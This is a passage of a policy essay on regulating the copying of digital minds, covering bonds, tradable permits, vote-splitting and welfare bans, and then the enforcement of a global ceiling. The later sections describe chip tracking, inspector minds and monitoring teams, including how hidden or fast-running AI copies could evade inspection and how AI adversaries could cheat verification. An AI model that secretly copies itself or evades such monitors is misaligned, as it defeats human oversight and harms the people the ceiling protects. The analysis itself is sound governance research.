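Lineages could also limit the damage that one changed member does to the others. Suppose the five own their 500 units in common, and one of them makes 95 copies of herself. The 100 members now have 5 units each, so the other four have lost 95 per cent of their income. If each of the five had owned her 100 units separately, the copier and her copies would have about 1 unit each and the other four would still have 100. A lineage that shares its wealth therefore has the same problem as Hardin's pasture, on a smaller scale, unless its members sign contracts that restrict copying.

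Bostrom's remaining doubt concerns a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. Suppose a million minds all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future. Preserving it would require 1 unit from each of them, and each would be willing to give 10. If they all contributed, each would gain 9. But one mind's contribution makes almost no difference, so each uses its unit for something else and eudaemonic life disappears. They could sign a contract under which nobody contributed unless enough others did, but each would still prefer to stay out and let the others sign.

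This objection does not apply under mandate (b), which does not require the singleton to preserve any particular way of life. It is serious under mandate (c), which also requires the singleton to keep competition from destroying what people value. Even then, the obvious remedy is a tax that pays for a conservation fund. If the fund paid a fixed amount to each lineage, copying would not exhaust it.

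### Minds that own little

The two lineages live entirely on income from resources. Most people today depend mainly on wages, which copying can reduce without taking anyone's property. Hardin's argument leaves out this effect. Collins, in *Population and the tragedy of the commons*, cites the high wages that followed the Black Death as evidence that one family's size affects other families. Medieval Europe had no welfare state, so family size can matter to outsiders even without one. Lower wages benefit employers, so society as a whole need not be poorer, but that does little for a worker who employs nobody.

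A small amount of property can make up for a large fall in wages. In the earlier worked example, copying cut the wage from 1 to 0.1 and raised the rent on each unit of resources from 0.25 to 2.5. A mind that owned 0.4 units, a tenth of an equal share, would have had an income of 1.1 both before and after, and any mind that owned more would have gained. The singleton could therefore protect everybody from the fall in wages by giving each of them a modest amount of property before copying began. But it would have to take that property from somebody, which mandate (b) normally forbids.

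Hanson would rather let people protect themselves by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, or by saving more. If most humans held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, most of them could stop working and still get richer. Hanson sees two difficulties. Tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into real estate, and some people will fail to spread their risks and later demand that politicians rescue them. A singleton that only protected property would have to refuse those demands.

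Caplan thinks even a subsistence income could leave room for a good life. Entertainment would become very cheap compared with children, so anyone willing to forgo a child could have enormous fun. But he was writing about biological humans, whose subsistence income has to cover the cost of raising the next generation, so those who have no children save that money. A digital mind does not have to be replaced, so its subsistence income pays only for running it, and it saves nothing by not copying itself.

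New copies might be in the weakest position of all, because a copy that starts life without savings has to accept whatever work is available from its first day. *Re: The Poor Masses* notes that a desert farmer may own plenty of land and still have to trade it for water. If people must trade to survive, their freedom to refuse a deal means very little, and the paper gives this as a reason for starting to take economic coercion "much more seriously". The singleton could require a copy's maker to give the copy some money, for instance by posting a bond, but that would be a condition on copying, which goes beyond enforcing property.

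### Are fixed shares a limit by another name?

In the two-lineage example, total income is 1,000 units and each mind costs 1 unit to run, so at most 1,000 minds can run. This scarcity would exist without any law, and property only determines whose copies run. If better technology halves the cost of running a mind, owners can run 2,000 minds, whereas a global ceiling of 1,000 would still allow only 1,000. The singleton would also have to count minds to enforce a quota, but it doesn't have to count them to enforce property.

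A mind that owns nothing may not care about this distinction, because it cannot afford a copy in either case. The distinction is also weaker if the singleton assigned the original shares. In Córdoba and Liu's basic model, more land leads to more descendants, so a singleton that divides up the land in effect decides how large each lineage will be.

Ordinary property rights do not keep shares fixed, either. A restrained lineage could sell all its land to a copying lineage and spend the money. To ensure that every lineage kept its share forever, the singleton would have to forbid such sales, which would give each lineage a permanent, non-transferable allowance of resources for running minds. This would be close to a quota, although each lineage could still choose how many minds to run on its allowance. It would also go beyond mandate (b), which protects an owner's right to sell property as well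 as to keep it.

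## What rules on copying have been proposed, and are they fair?

Property rules limit copying only indirectly, by making each lineage pay for its own copies. Other proposals would regulate copying itself. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) call for a coordinated population policy, in which societies use enough foresight in deciding which new beings to create to avoid both Malthusian poverty and the erosion of democracy. To find advice that people of most political persuasions could accept, they ask how superintelligent AI should change each person's existing views. Someone who opposes all population policy today, for example, would have reason to oppose it less.

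Bostrom and colleagues argue that no welfare system could support unlimited offspring, so a society must either set conditions on creating new minds or risk having vast numbers of them who receive only what they need to keep working and are shut down when they stop being profitable. They prefer setting conditions, especially if the most productive workers turn out to feel little pleasure.

They also want the arrangements ready in advance. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Assuming the first one arrived by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample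 probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, but even a much slower increase would leave little time to design a population policy from scratch.

### A bond for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Bostrom and colleagues describe a version in which the maker of a mind first sets aside enough money to guarantee it an adequate quality of life. They would also allow occasional "free" offspring while the economy was growing, at a rate that kept the population from outgrowing the economy.

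A bond stops people from making copies at public expense, but it keeps wages up only if it is large enough. In the worked example, running a mind takes 0.1 units a year, and at 5 per cent interest a bond of 2 units would pay for that forever. If the maker collects the copy's wages, this bond doesn't reduce the population, because the maker gives up 0.1 units a year in interest, which is what the copy would have cost to run anyway. Copying therefore continues until the wage falls to 0.1, as it would without a bond. A bond of 10 units would give the copy 0.5 a year, and nobody could profit from another copy once the wage had fallen to 0.5.

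| Yearly income the bond guarantees | Bond at 5 per cent interest | Wage at which copying stops | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |

Much therefore depends on what counts as an adequate life. A legislature that raised the standard would in effect cap the population. If the law also let copies keep their wages, hardly anybody would make copies for profit, and the population would depend on how many minds wanted relatives and could afford them.

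If interest rates halved, the 2-unit bond would cover only half of the copy's running costs. Short-lived copies are a bigger problem, because an employer who makes a copy for one hour's work could argue that it needs only an hour's upkeep, about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a copy that has agreed to end after an hour is owed anything more.

A single jurisdiction could protect its welfare system by requiring a bond from anyone who makes a copy there or brings one in. The bond would not protect wages unless the jurisdiction also kept out work done abroad by unbonded copies.

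### Quotas and tradable permits

The model for tradable permits is a scheme for human births that the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (De la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes it in full. Each girl would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady. Certificates would be divided into units called "deci-children", and a woman with ten units could have one legal child. People who wanted large families would buy units from the poor, nuns and maiden aunts. Boulding admitted that the idea mostly made people laugh, but he thought it combined the least social control with the most individual liberty. He also expected it to equalise incomes, since the rich would become poor by having many children and the poor would become rich by selling their units.

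Later writers amended the scheme. Heer wanted the government to buy licences to offset unlicensed births, and to give new ones to a mother whose child died before 18. Daly would issue licences at birth and let people leave them in their wills.

Boulding's scheme would need larger changes to regulate copying, because it relies on everybody dying eventually. Suppose 100 digital minds that never die each receive a licence for one copy, and each copy receives one too. This rate would keep a human population steady, but the number of digital minds would grow by 100 with every round. To prevent that growth, each licence would have to cover one running mind and become available again when that mind stopped. An owner could then profit by deleting an old mind to make room for a more productive one. Heer's replacement licences would create the same incentive.

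A quota may also do little for the minds under it, because the gains can go to whoever owns the permits. With a quota of 100 in the worked example, the wage is 0.5 and the running cost is 0.1, so a permit is worth up to 0.4 a year. A mind that owns its permit keeps the whole wage. If minds must rent their permits, competition can push the rent up to 0.4, which returns the minds to subsistence and makes the permit holders rich. Boulding's equalising effect depends on children being expensive, which makes rich parents poorer. The effect might reverse for digital minds, because a copy that earns more than it costs makes its maker richer.

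De la Croix and Gosseries model permits for human families and find that expensive permits help the poor while cheap ones help the rich. In their model, less skilled parents want more children, so they buy permits when they are cheap and sell them when they are expensive. The paper also considers a global scheme, and finds that allocating permits to countries in proportion to existing births would redistribute even more. Applied to copies, the same rule would probably favour the rich. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expect companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, mainly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China, so permits based on existing numbers would go mainly to those countries.

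A single jurisdiction could protect its residents' incomes by issuing permits for minds that run on its territory, if it also restricted trade. But a firm without a permit could run its copies elsewhere, and some of the experts named oceans and outer space as possible sites. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when copies earn their own living, the world would need global coordination to avoid a Malthusian outcome.

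### Dividing votes among copies

Copying also lets a politician create supporters. Bostrom and colleagues say democracies would have to deny some persons equal votes, limit how many persons who would qualify for a vote can be created, or let power go to whoever paid for the most voters. One way to deny equal votes is to make votes hereditary. A voter who creates a new eligible being splits their existing share with it, so the "clan" as a whole never gains votes.

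This rule doesn't limit copying and costs the economy nothing, so a jurisdiction could adopt it alone without falling behind its rivals. The singleton would need its own version only if it held elections itself.

The rule fails if it covers only exact copies, because a politician could train new minds from scratch to share her opinions. Bostrom and colleagues therefore apply it to these minds too, and to biological children. Two parents and their three grown children would then share two votes. Few human families would accept this, and after several generations people's votes would depend on how many children their ancestors had. A country could exempt human children, but then it would have one rule for humans and another for digital minds.

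Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers. Somebody who replaced one fast mind with ten slow ones would then gain no voting power. But a rich mind could gain influence by buying speed, and so could a mind whose job required it to run fast.

### A ban on lives that are not good enough

Bostrom and Shulman say that society must regulate AI reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. A life could fall short because others treat the mind badly, or because its design makes it suffer however well they treat it. They also want digital minds to spend an overwhelming portion of their subjective time having experiences that are better than neutral.

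Nobody yet knows how to measure the welfare of digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues point out that treatment that would harm an animal may be harmless to a digital mind with a different makeup. A mind inside a processor may also have no face or voice to show distress. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad disagreed on whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance, though they leaned slightly towards yes.

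*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind that people may create. It adds that these standards should not depend on consensus about which systems are conscious, because consensus is unlikely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) similarly defines digital minds by traits that outsiders can observe. It is easier to tell whether a system looks like a moral patient than whether it is one. A government could enforce a rule based on observable traits, but a firm might evade it by removing those traits from a system that still suffers.

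Of all these rules, the ban on creating miserable minds has the strongest case for being global. One jurisdiction could enforce it at home, but firms could move abroad and create such minds there, and each one would partly defeat the ban's purpose. Limits that protect local wages, by contrast, can work even while foreigners copy freely. Bostrom and Shulman prefer multilateral action, and they advise the most conscientious countries and companies not to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind. In 2023 they still thought it premature to call for government regulation.

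### Taxes on some minds and subsidies for others

Bostrom prefers his tax on outsourcing to a ban. He considers a ban crude because he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. With a tax, minds would still outsource where the returns were greatest, and the government could set the rate high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

Suppose a mind that likes to play takes a tenth of its time off and produces 0.9 units, while a mind that only works produces 1. If half of all minds play, a tax of 0.05 on each worker pays for a subsidy of 0.05 to each player, and everybody has 0.95. If only one mind in a hundred plays, a tax of 0.001 on each worker is enough to equalize what everybody has. The tax needed to protect players is smallest when they are rare, which is also when they most need protection.

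If workers and players had equal incomes and were equally keen to copy themselves, workers would not outnumber players over time. But both could still multiply until everyone was at subsistence, so the tax protects the variety of minds but not their incomes. Officials would also have to decide who was really playing, since any mind could do a token amount of play to collect the subsidy.

Bostrom's worry about faster-growing rivals applies to any jurisdiction that tries this alone. If half its minds play, the jurisdiction loses 5 per cent of its output. It can withstand that if the loss happens only once and doesn't also slow growth, and if the singleton prevents conquest. Migration may be the greater problem, because workers would leave to avoid the tax and players would arrive to collect the subsidy.

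A tax on unconscious modules wrongs nobody, but some of the minds that never play would be conscious and might sincerely prefer to work. Taxing them to support other people's play needs a better justification than efficiency.

### Reproductive liberty and equal status

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that limits on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans. They also propose two principles that seem to forbid a separate rule for software. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

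A faithful emulation of a woman would therefore have the same status as the woman herself. If she can have a fourth child without permission, but her emulation needs a permit for its first copy, the law seems to create a lower caste. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Digital minds may soon raise this objection themselves. Most experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim, consistently and without prompting, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection or civil rights. The experts thought that within a decade the public might give moderate support to protecting digital minds from harm, but only limited support to full civil rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans, which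 would protect a mind without entitling it to make more minds. It also warns that some other rights could make it easier for digital minds to take over.

### The garden-debris argument

Shulman and Bostrom reply to the objection with a thought experiment. Suppose humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict by law how fast people could reproduce, perhaps through a bond or a quota. Otherwise, if at least some people created enormous numbers of children they could not support, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. If humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. The creator might have to share a vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, insofar as such rules would be acceptable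 for humans with these abilities, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination. The rule depends on what a being can do, and a human with a reactor would face it too. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status does not require identical treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain. They compare limits on reproduction to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the political speech of billionaires because billionaires can buy far more of it than other people.

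The thought experiment supports bonds, but it doesn't support a quota on copies whose makers have already provided for them. If the owner of a reactor is very rich and gives each baby a generous endowment, the welfare system is in no danger, so the argument gives no reason to stop her after ten babies or even a thousand. Such a quota might keep wages up, but people don't normally think a government may forbid births to protect other workers' pay. The argument about votes is a stronger reason for a quota, although dividing the votes would solve that problem without limiting how many children anyone has.

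The argument also concerns extraordinary speed. An emulation that wants one copy every 30 years reproduces no faster than a human, so a rule based on abilities should not restrict it. But it is hard to decide whose years to count. If the law counts calendar years, an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a human must wait 30,000 years of its own experience for a child, which seems unfair. If the law counts the emulation's own years, the emulation may copy itself every 11 days, and its lineage could grow a thousandfold in less than four months.

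Much of the copying would not involve reproductive liberty. People value this liberty because they want to decide for themselves whether to have a family, and a company that makes workers has no such interest. If companies make most digital minds, a government could regulate most copying without restricting anyone's family life. The objection still applies to emulations and other minds that want descendants.

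### Critics of the equality argument

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that equal treatment need not mean equal basic incomes. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few of their other citizens call this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This is a convincing case for unequal payments, but it doesn't make a guaranteed income compatible with unlimited copying.

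The same critic thinks the substrate principle is misnamed. It protects only conscious beings, so someone who believes that consciousness requires biological neurons could accept it and still deny that any software has interests. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even AI systems without sentience could in principle be persons on the philosopher John Rawls's political conception, if they had the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. If that is right, a state could not justify refusing such systems votes or offspring merely by showing that they feel nothing.

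Bostrom and Shulman discuss adapting human rights, including freedom of reproduction, to digital minds. This may treat digital minds too much like humans. People evolved to want children, but designers could choose whether a digital mind wants to reproduce. Being refused a copy might therefore be a tragedy for some minds and not matter to others. It might be kinder to build minds that do not want to multiply than to build minds that do and then stop them.

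Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar question, whether people may design minds that willingly uphold human privileges. They grant that it would be troubling to engineer a child's desires before birth. But a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and might be able to do so without leaving suppressed desires. This approach would not help an emulation, which starts with a human's desires. The approach would also need protection from selection, which favours minds that want copies of themselves.

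### The record of human population control

Governments have limited human births before, sometimes cruelly. According to Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty* (2011), fear of a population explosion from the 1960s to the 1980s led to policies ranging from free condoms to involuntary sterilisation in India and forced abortion in China. Within five decades, the perceived problem had practically reversed. De la Croix and Gosseries object that coercion reduces people's freedom and may not achieve its goals. The philosopher Suppes thinks China relied mostly on pressure from local communities, which he considers very effective, but as a libertarian he is unhappy with that too. He would give each person one tradable birthright, so a couple could have two children without buying any more.

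A singleton could abuse powers over copying more easily than any state, because nobody could flee abroad. It might refuse copying licences to a lineage that criticised it. If every other lineage doubled weekly, that lineage's size relative to theirs would fall to less than a thousandth of its former value in ten weeks. This is a reason to prefer bonds and tradable permits, which work by general rules, to licences that an official can refuse.

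In other respects, limiting copies differs from limiting human births. The worst abuses in India and China were assaults on people's bodies, but a government can refuse permission for a copy without touching anybody. Somebody could also copy a saved mind decades later, whereas a woman cannot get back the years in which she could have had children. A limit that was too strict would do less lasting damage, because copying could make up a shortage of digital minds within weeks, while a country with too few 20-year-olds has to wait 20 years for more. A limit that is too loose is harder to correct, because the extra minds already exist and may want to go on living.

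Unlicensed copies could fare worse than children born in breach of human quotas, because an official who deletes such a copy may be killing somebody with an adult's memories and plans. Heer's proposal for unlicensed babies suggests a more humane response, in which the copy lives, its maker pays a fine, and the government buys back a permit to keep the total steady. But if the singleton always spares illegal copies, a maker who can afford the fines can make as many as it likes. The singleton could hold the limit without killing anyone only by stopping copies before they start, which would require knowing what private computers are running.

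## How could a global ceiling be enforced, and how much could be delegated?

A singleton that knew what every private computer was running would have a great deal of power, so it matters how much of the regulation it could delegate. In an intermediate design, the singleton sets a global ceiling and divides it among jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction decides which of its minds may copy themselves. This stops any jurisdiction from undercutting the rest by copying freely, as it could under purely local limits, and the singleton doesn't have to choose among individual minds.

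### Ten thousand places

Suppose the singleton's domain has 10,000 units of resources, and production follows the formula in the earlier worked example. Without a limit, the population would grow to 250,000 minds, each earning its running cost of 0.1. To keep wages at 0.5, the singleton sets a ceiling of 10,000 minds. It gives 6,000 places to one jurisdiction, East, and 4,000 to another, West.

East auctions its places every year. Like the permits in the earlier quota example, each place is worth up to 0.4 a year, so the auction can raise 2,400 units. If East shares this money equally among its residents, each gets back the 0.4 it paid. If East spends the money on monuments, its residents live at subsistence, which the ceiling was meant to prevent. The most productive lineages will probably outbid the others, and copies of one mind may end up filling all 6,000 places.

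West allocates places by inheritance. When a mind stops running, its place goes to an heir it has named, which may be a new copy of itself. Old lineages survive even if they are not very productive, but a newcomer without a benefactor can never get in.

The singleton can leave these choices alone, but it still has to verify that:

- East and West have issued no more than 10,000 places between them;
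- every running mind has a place of its own;
- a mind has really stopped running before its heir starts;
- West gives up any place that it sells to East;
- nobody is running minds outside both jurisdictions, for instance at sea or in orbit.

It doesn't need to know who holds the places, what they paid, or what they think about anything.

It can't take the first item on trust, because East profits from cheating. Suppose the two jurisdictions share one labour market and East secretly sells 600 extra places. The wage falls everywhere from 0.5 to about 0.486. East's auction revenue rises from 2,400 to about 2,545, while West's residents lose a total of 57 units. If East cared only about revenue, it would sell about 66,000 places, eleven times its allotment, and the wage would drop to 0.19.

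### Lessons from shared resources and capped emissions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that long-lasting arrangements for larger resources were nested, with small groups managing their own affairs within bigger ones. In one case from the Philippines, nine irrigation groups formed a federation to coordinate maintenance of a dam, and each group divided labour and water among its own members.

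East and West resemble these groups, with the singleton as their federation. But the farmers built their federation themselves. Neighbours may also see a farmer who takes water out of turn, whereas nobody notices a hidden copy, which lowers everyone else's income by only a tiny amount.

Ostrom also described failures. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns with their beach nets, and the authorities could keep out new nets. Under political pressure, the authorities stopped doing so, and the nets multiplied until there were far too many for the fish. Officials in East might make similar exceptions for a lineage with powerful friends.

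Emissions trading is a closer comparison, because a central authority fixes the total and lets others trade within it. The United States began such a programme for sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1995. The stations had to measure their emissions continuously, any that ran short of permits owed an automatic fine, and almost all of them complied. The European Union's carbon market started less well in 2005. Each member state planned how many permits to give its own firms, and many were generous. In 2006 the first audited figures showed that firms had more permits than emissions. The price collapsed, and by the end of 2007 the permits were almost worthless, partly because firms could not save them for the next period. Since 2013 the EU has set a single cap itself. These cases suggest that the singleton can safely let East and West distribute places but should not let them influence how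 many there are.

A jurisdiction may also fail to stop cheating on its own territory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect and trace the emissions because the gas drifts to monitoring stations. Digital minds give off nothing comparable except heat, so the singleton cannot check the total without looking for the hardware.

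### What should the ceiling count?

A limit of 10,000 minds does not restrict how fast they run. Suppose hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, and owners buy more speed whenever the extra work pays for it. In the example, they keep buying until each mind runs 25 times as fast, at which point the 10,000 minds do as much work as the 250,000 in the unregulated population. Each mind then earns 2.5 a year and spends all of it on hardware, so the minds are back at subsistence even though everyone has obeyed the ceiling.

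Counting minds also rewards anyone who can make several minds look like one. A firm might link ten lawyers so closely that the law treats them as one mind, taking up one place under the ceiling. Bostrom's outsourcers, who rent parts of their thinking from others, would be even harder to count. And Bostrom and Shulman think an AI might be able to create conscious beings inside its own mind, where an ordinary census would miss them.

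The singleton could instead limit computing power to the amount that runs 10,000 minds at ordinary speed. This limits the total work the minds can do, and therefore protects wages, however the minds are arranged. But it doesn't limit the number of minds. The same hardware could run one enormous mind, or ten million minds at a thousandth of ordinary speed, and if each of those ten million had a vote, they would outvote everyone else.

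Better software would weaken this ceiling too. If minds needed half as much computing power, the same chips would run 20,000 of them and the wage would fall to 0.35, although each mind would also cost less to run. To keep the wage at 0.5, the singleton would have to take away half the hardware that minds were already living on.

A third possibility is to count years of experience. A ceiling of 10,000 years of experience per calendar year would treat a mind running at ten times ordinary speed like ten ordinary minds, and better software would not weaken it. But it would be harder to check than a ceiling on chips, because somebody would have to look inside each computer to see which minds were running and how fast, whereas anyone with access to a data centre can count chips.

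The right unit for the ceiling depends on its purpose. Protecting wages requires a limit on total work, while protecting elections requires a limit on the number of voters, unless copies divide their original's vote. The singleton could delegate part of the choice by giving East and West shares of computing power and letting each decide how many minds to run. East might run 600 minds at ten times ordinary speed, and West might run 40,000 at a tenth of ordinary speed.

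### Controlling the hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of AI treaties into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding chips that are already hidden, and preventing forbidden uses of the chips the authorities supervise. The paper is about dangerous AI development, but enforcing a ceiling on digital minds would involve the same tasks.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that the best AI chips need, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the required lithography machines. An authority could follow each chip from the factory to a supervised data centre and, as a last resort, stop production. This would be a powerful check on copying, because a hidden lineage without new chips could keep doubling every week only as far as better software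 let it fit more minds on the chips it had.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcing a ceiling. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but have matched only 15 per cent to a specific facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing could leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owners try to hide it.

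A ceiling can still protect wages with a million chips missing, because they are about 5 per cent of the total, and 5 per cent more minds would lower the wage in the example only from 0.5 to 0.488. Missing chips are a bigger problem for a ban on creating miserable minds, because if one chip can run one mind, somebody could keep a hundred slaves in a container.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which supervised chips would be subject to inspections, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and remote switches. If inspectors could not be sure that a chip was obeying the rules, its operator would have to turn it off.

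This treaty would need large changes before it could enforce a ceiling on the number of digital minds. Some of its measures are meant to distinguish training a new AI system, which it may prohibit, from running a finished one, which it may permit. Copying a mind means running a finished one again, so the treaty might permit it. Turning off a suspicious chip is a sensible precaution when the chip holds an experiment, but if digital minds live on it, inspectors would at least have to save them and restart them elsewhere.

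It is also hard to tell what a chip is doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. It discusses programmable devices that would block disallowed functions. Such a device might prevent a mind from being started without a valid place under the ceiling. The paper reports that mechanisms of this general kind are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy.

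*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres. It also warns that highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to guard against. The minds inspected under a ceiling could be such adversaries, and any that wanted more copies would have a reason to cheat.

### Inspectors, treaty bots and monitoring teams

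Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

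Such inspections might take little labour. If each mind had its own computer, and each computer got a one-minute inspection every day, seven inspectors working around the clock could cover all 10,000. If somebody ran an illegal copy for an hour a day and the inspector came at a random time, the chance of catching it would be about one in 24 each day, or about 72 per cent over 30 days. But a copy that ran a thousand times faster could do an hour's work in under four seconds and would be much harder to catch. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

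They also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. East and West could build one together and make it transparent enough for both to understand, but one side might hide a flaw that the other cannot find, as with Assadi's jointly built robots. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. Hidden flaws would then be less of a worry, but the plan fails if the less skilled side can't design a good enough bot. For many purposes the bot would have to be at least as intelligent as a human. It also might not help with the original bargain, since East and West would still have to agree on who gets 6,000 places and who gets 4,000.

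Shulman proposes monitoring teams of copies from each lineage in the ruling coalition. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Every member would see the same information and could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public, and kept short to prevent codes. The program would regularly reset the monitors to an earlier saved state so that they could not pass on military secrets. East could then let West's monitors into its data centres without helping West plan an attack.

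This arrangement suits a delegated ceiling because West's monitors have a strong incentive to report East for selling extra places. It gives less protection to lineages outside the coalition, which have no monitors of their own, and East and West might agree to oversell at their expense.

Illegal copying may also be hard to punish, because members of a close-knit lineage may not mind being deleted. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions could instead target such a group's goals, or whoever created its members. For example, a lineage that made an illegal copy might be barred from replacing the next member that stops running. The copy could then go on living, and the total would return to the ceiling once that member stopped.

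### How far has verification come?

Much recent political effort has gone into locating chips. One method sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from a chip no more than 150 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method on H100s. NBC News reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had announced technology that could meet some requirements of the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law.

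The *Chip Security Act* (2025), from the office of Rep. Huizenga, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on certain exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Smuggling is the main reason for the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling US export-controlled H100s.

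The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes the bill and calls the required features "complex, costly, and unproven". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, another opponent, recalls the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for the US government. Officials promised that it was secure, but in 1994 a researcher found a major flaw. Every chip that houses a digital mind would need even more trustworthy security, because an intruder could kidnap or alter the person inside.

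Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will not help anyone count minds, because location checks could show that a chip was in Texas but not how many minds, if any, it was running. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area.

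### Existing rules on self-copying

Several statements and bills address AI systems that copy themselves. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists agreed on a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* reports that its red line on autonomous replication would allow an AI to copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a line that AI should not cross. A broader appeal in 2025 asked governments to have red lines in operation by the end of 2026, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the appeal did not specify any.

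Unlike these statements, the European Union's AI Act is law. Its preamble lists models making copies of themselves among the risks posed by the most powerful general-purpose AI. Providers of such AI must assess and reduce serious risks of this kind, but the preamble does not forbid copying.

In the United States, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, would fund research into ways to detect and prevent self-replication. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Rep. Ro Khanna that would call for controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet, and would temporarily ban models that improve themselves.

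The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would forbid anyone to develop, possess or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to every copy of such a system. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold measures training, so running more copies of a smaller system would not count toward it.

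The scientists' red line restricts who can decide to make a copy, but it doesn't limit the number of copies. A company could deliberately start a million copies without crossing it, even though an AI system that secretly copied itself once would cross it. A global ceiling would have to restrict the company too.

### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

A body that can see what every computer is running has more than minimal power, even if its purpose is minimal. Police who search a human's computer may find letters and photographs, but a search of a digital mind's computer could expose its thoughts. Whoever controls that hardware can also pause, copy or delete the mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept that protective laws might even have to cover an AI's private thoughts, in case it is abusing conscious beings it has created there.

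If such a body became oppressive, it might be impossible to remove. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance could help a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Shulman describes how copies of one loyal saved state could fill the army, the police and the bureaucracy, perhaps with as many copies as there are other residents. Regularly replacing them with fresh copies would keep them from changing their minds. A government could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or limits on reproduction, or to create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

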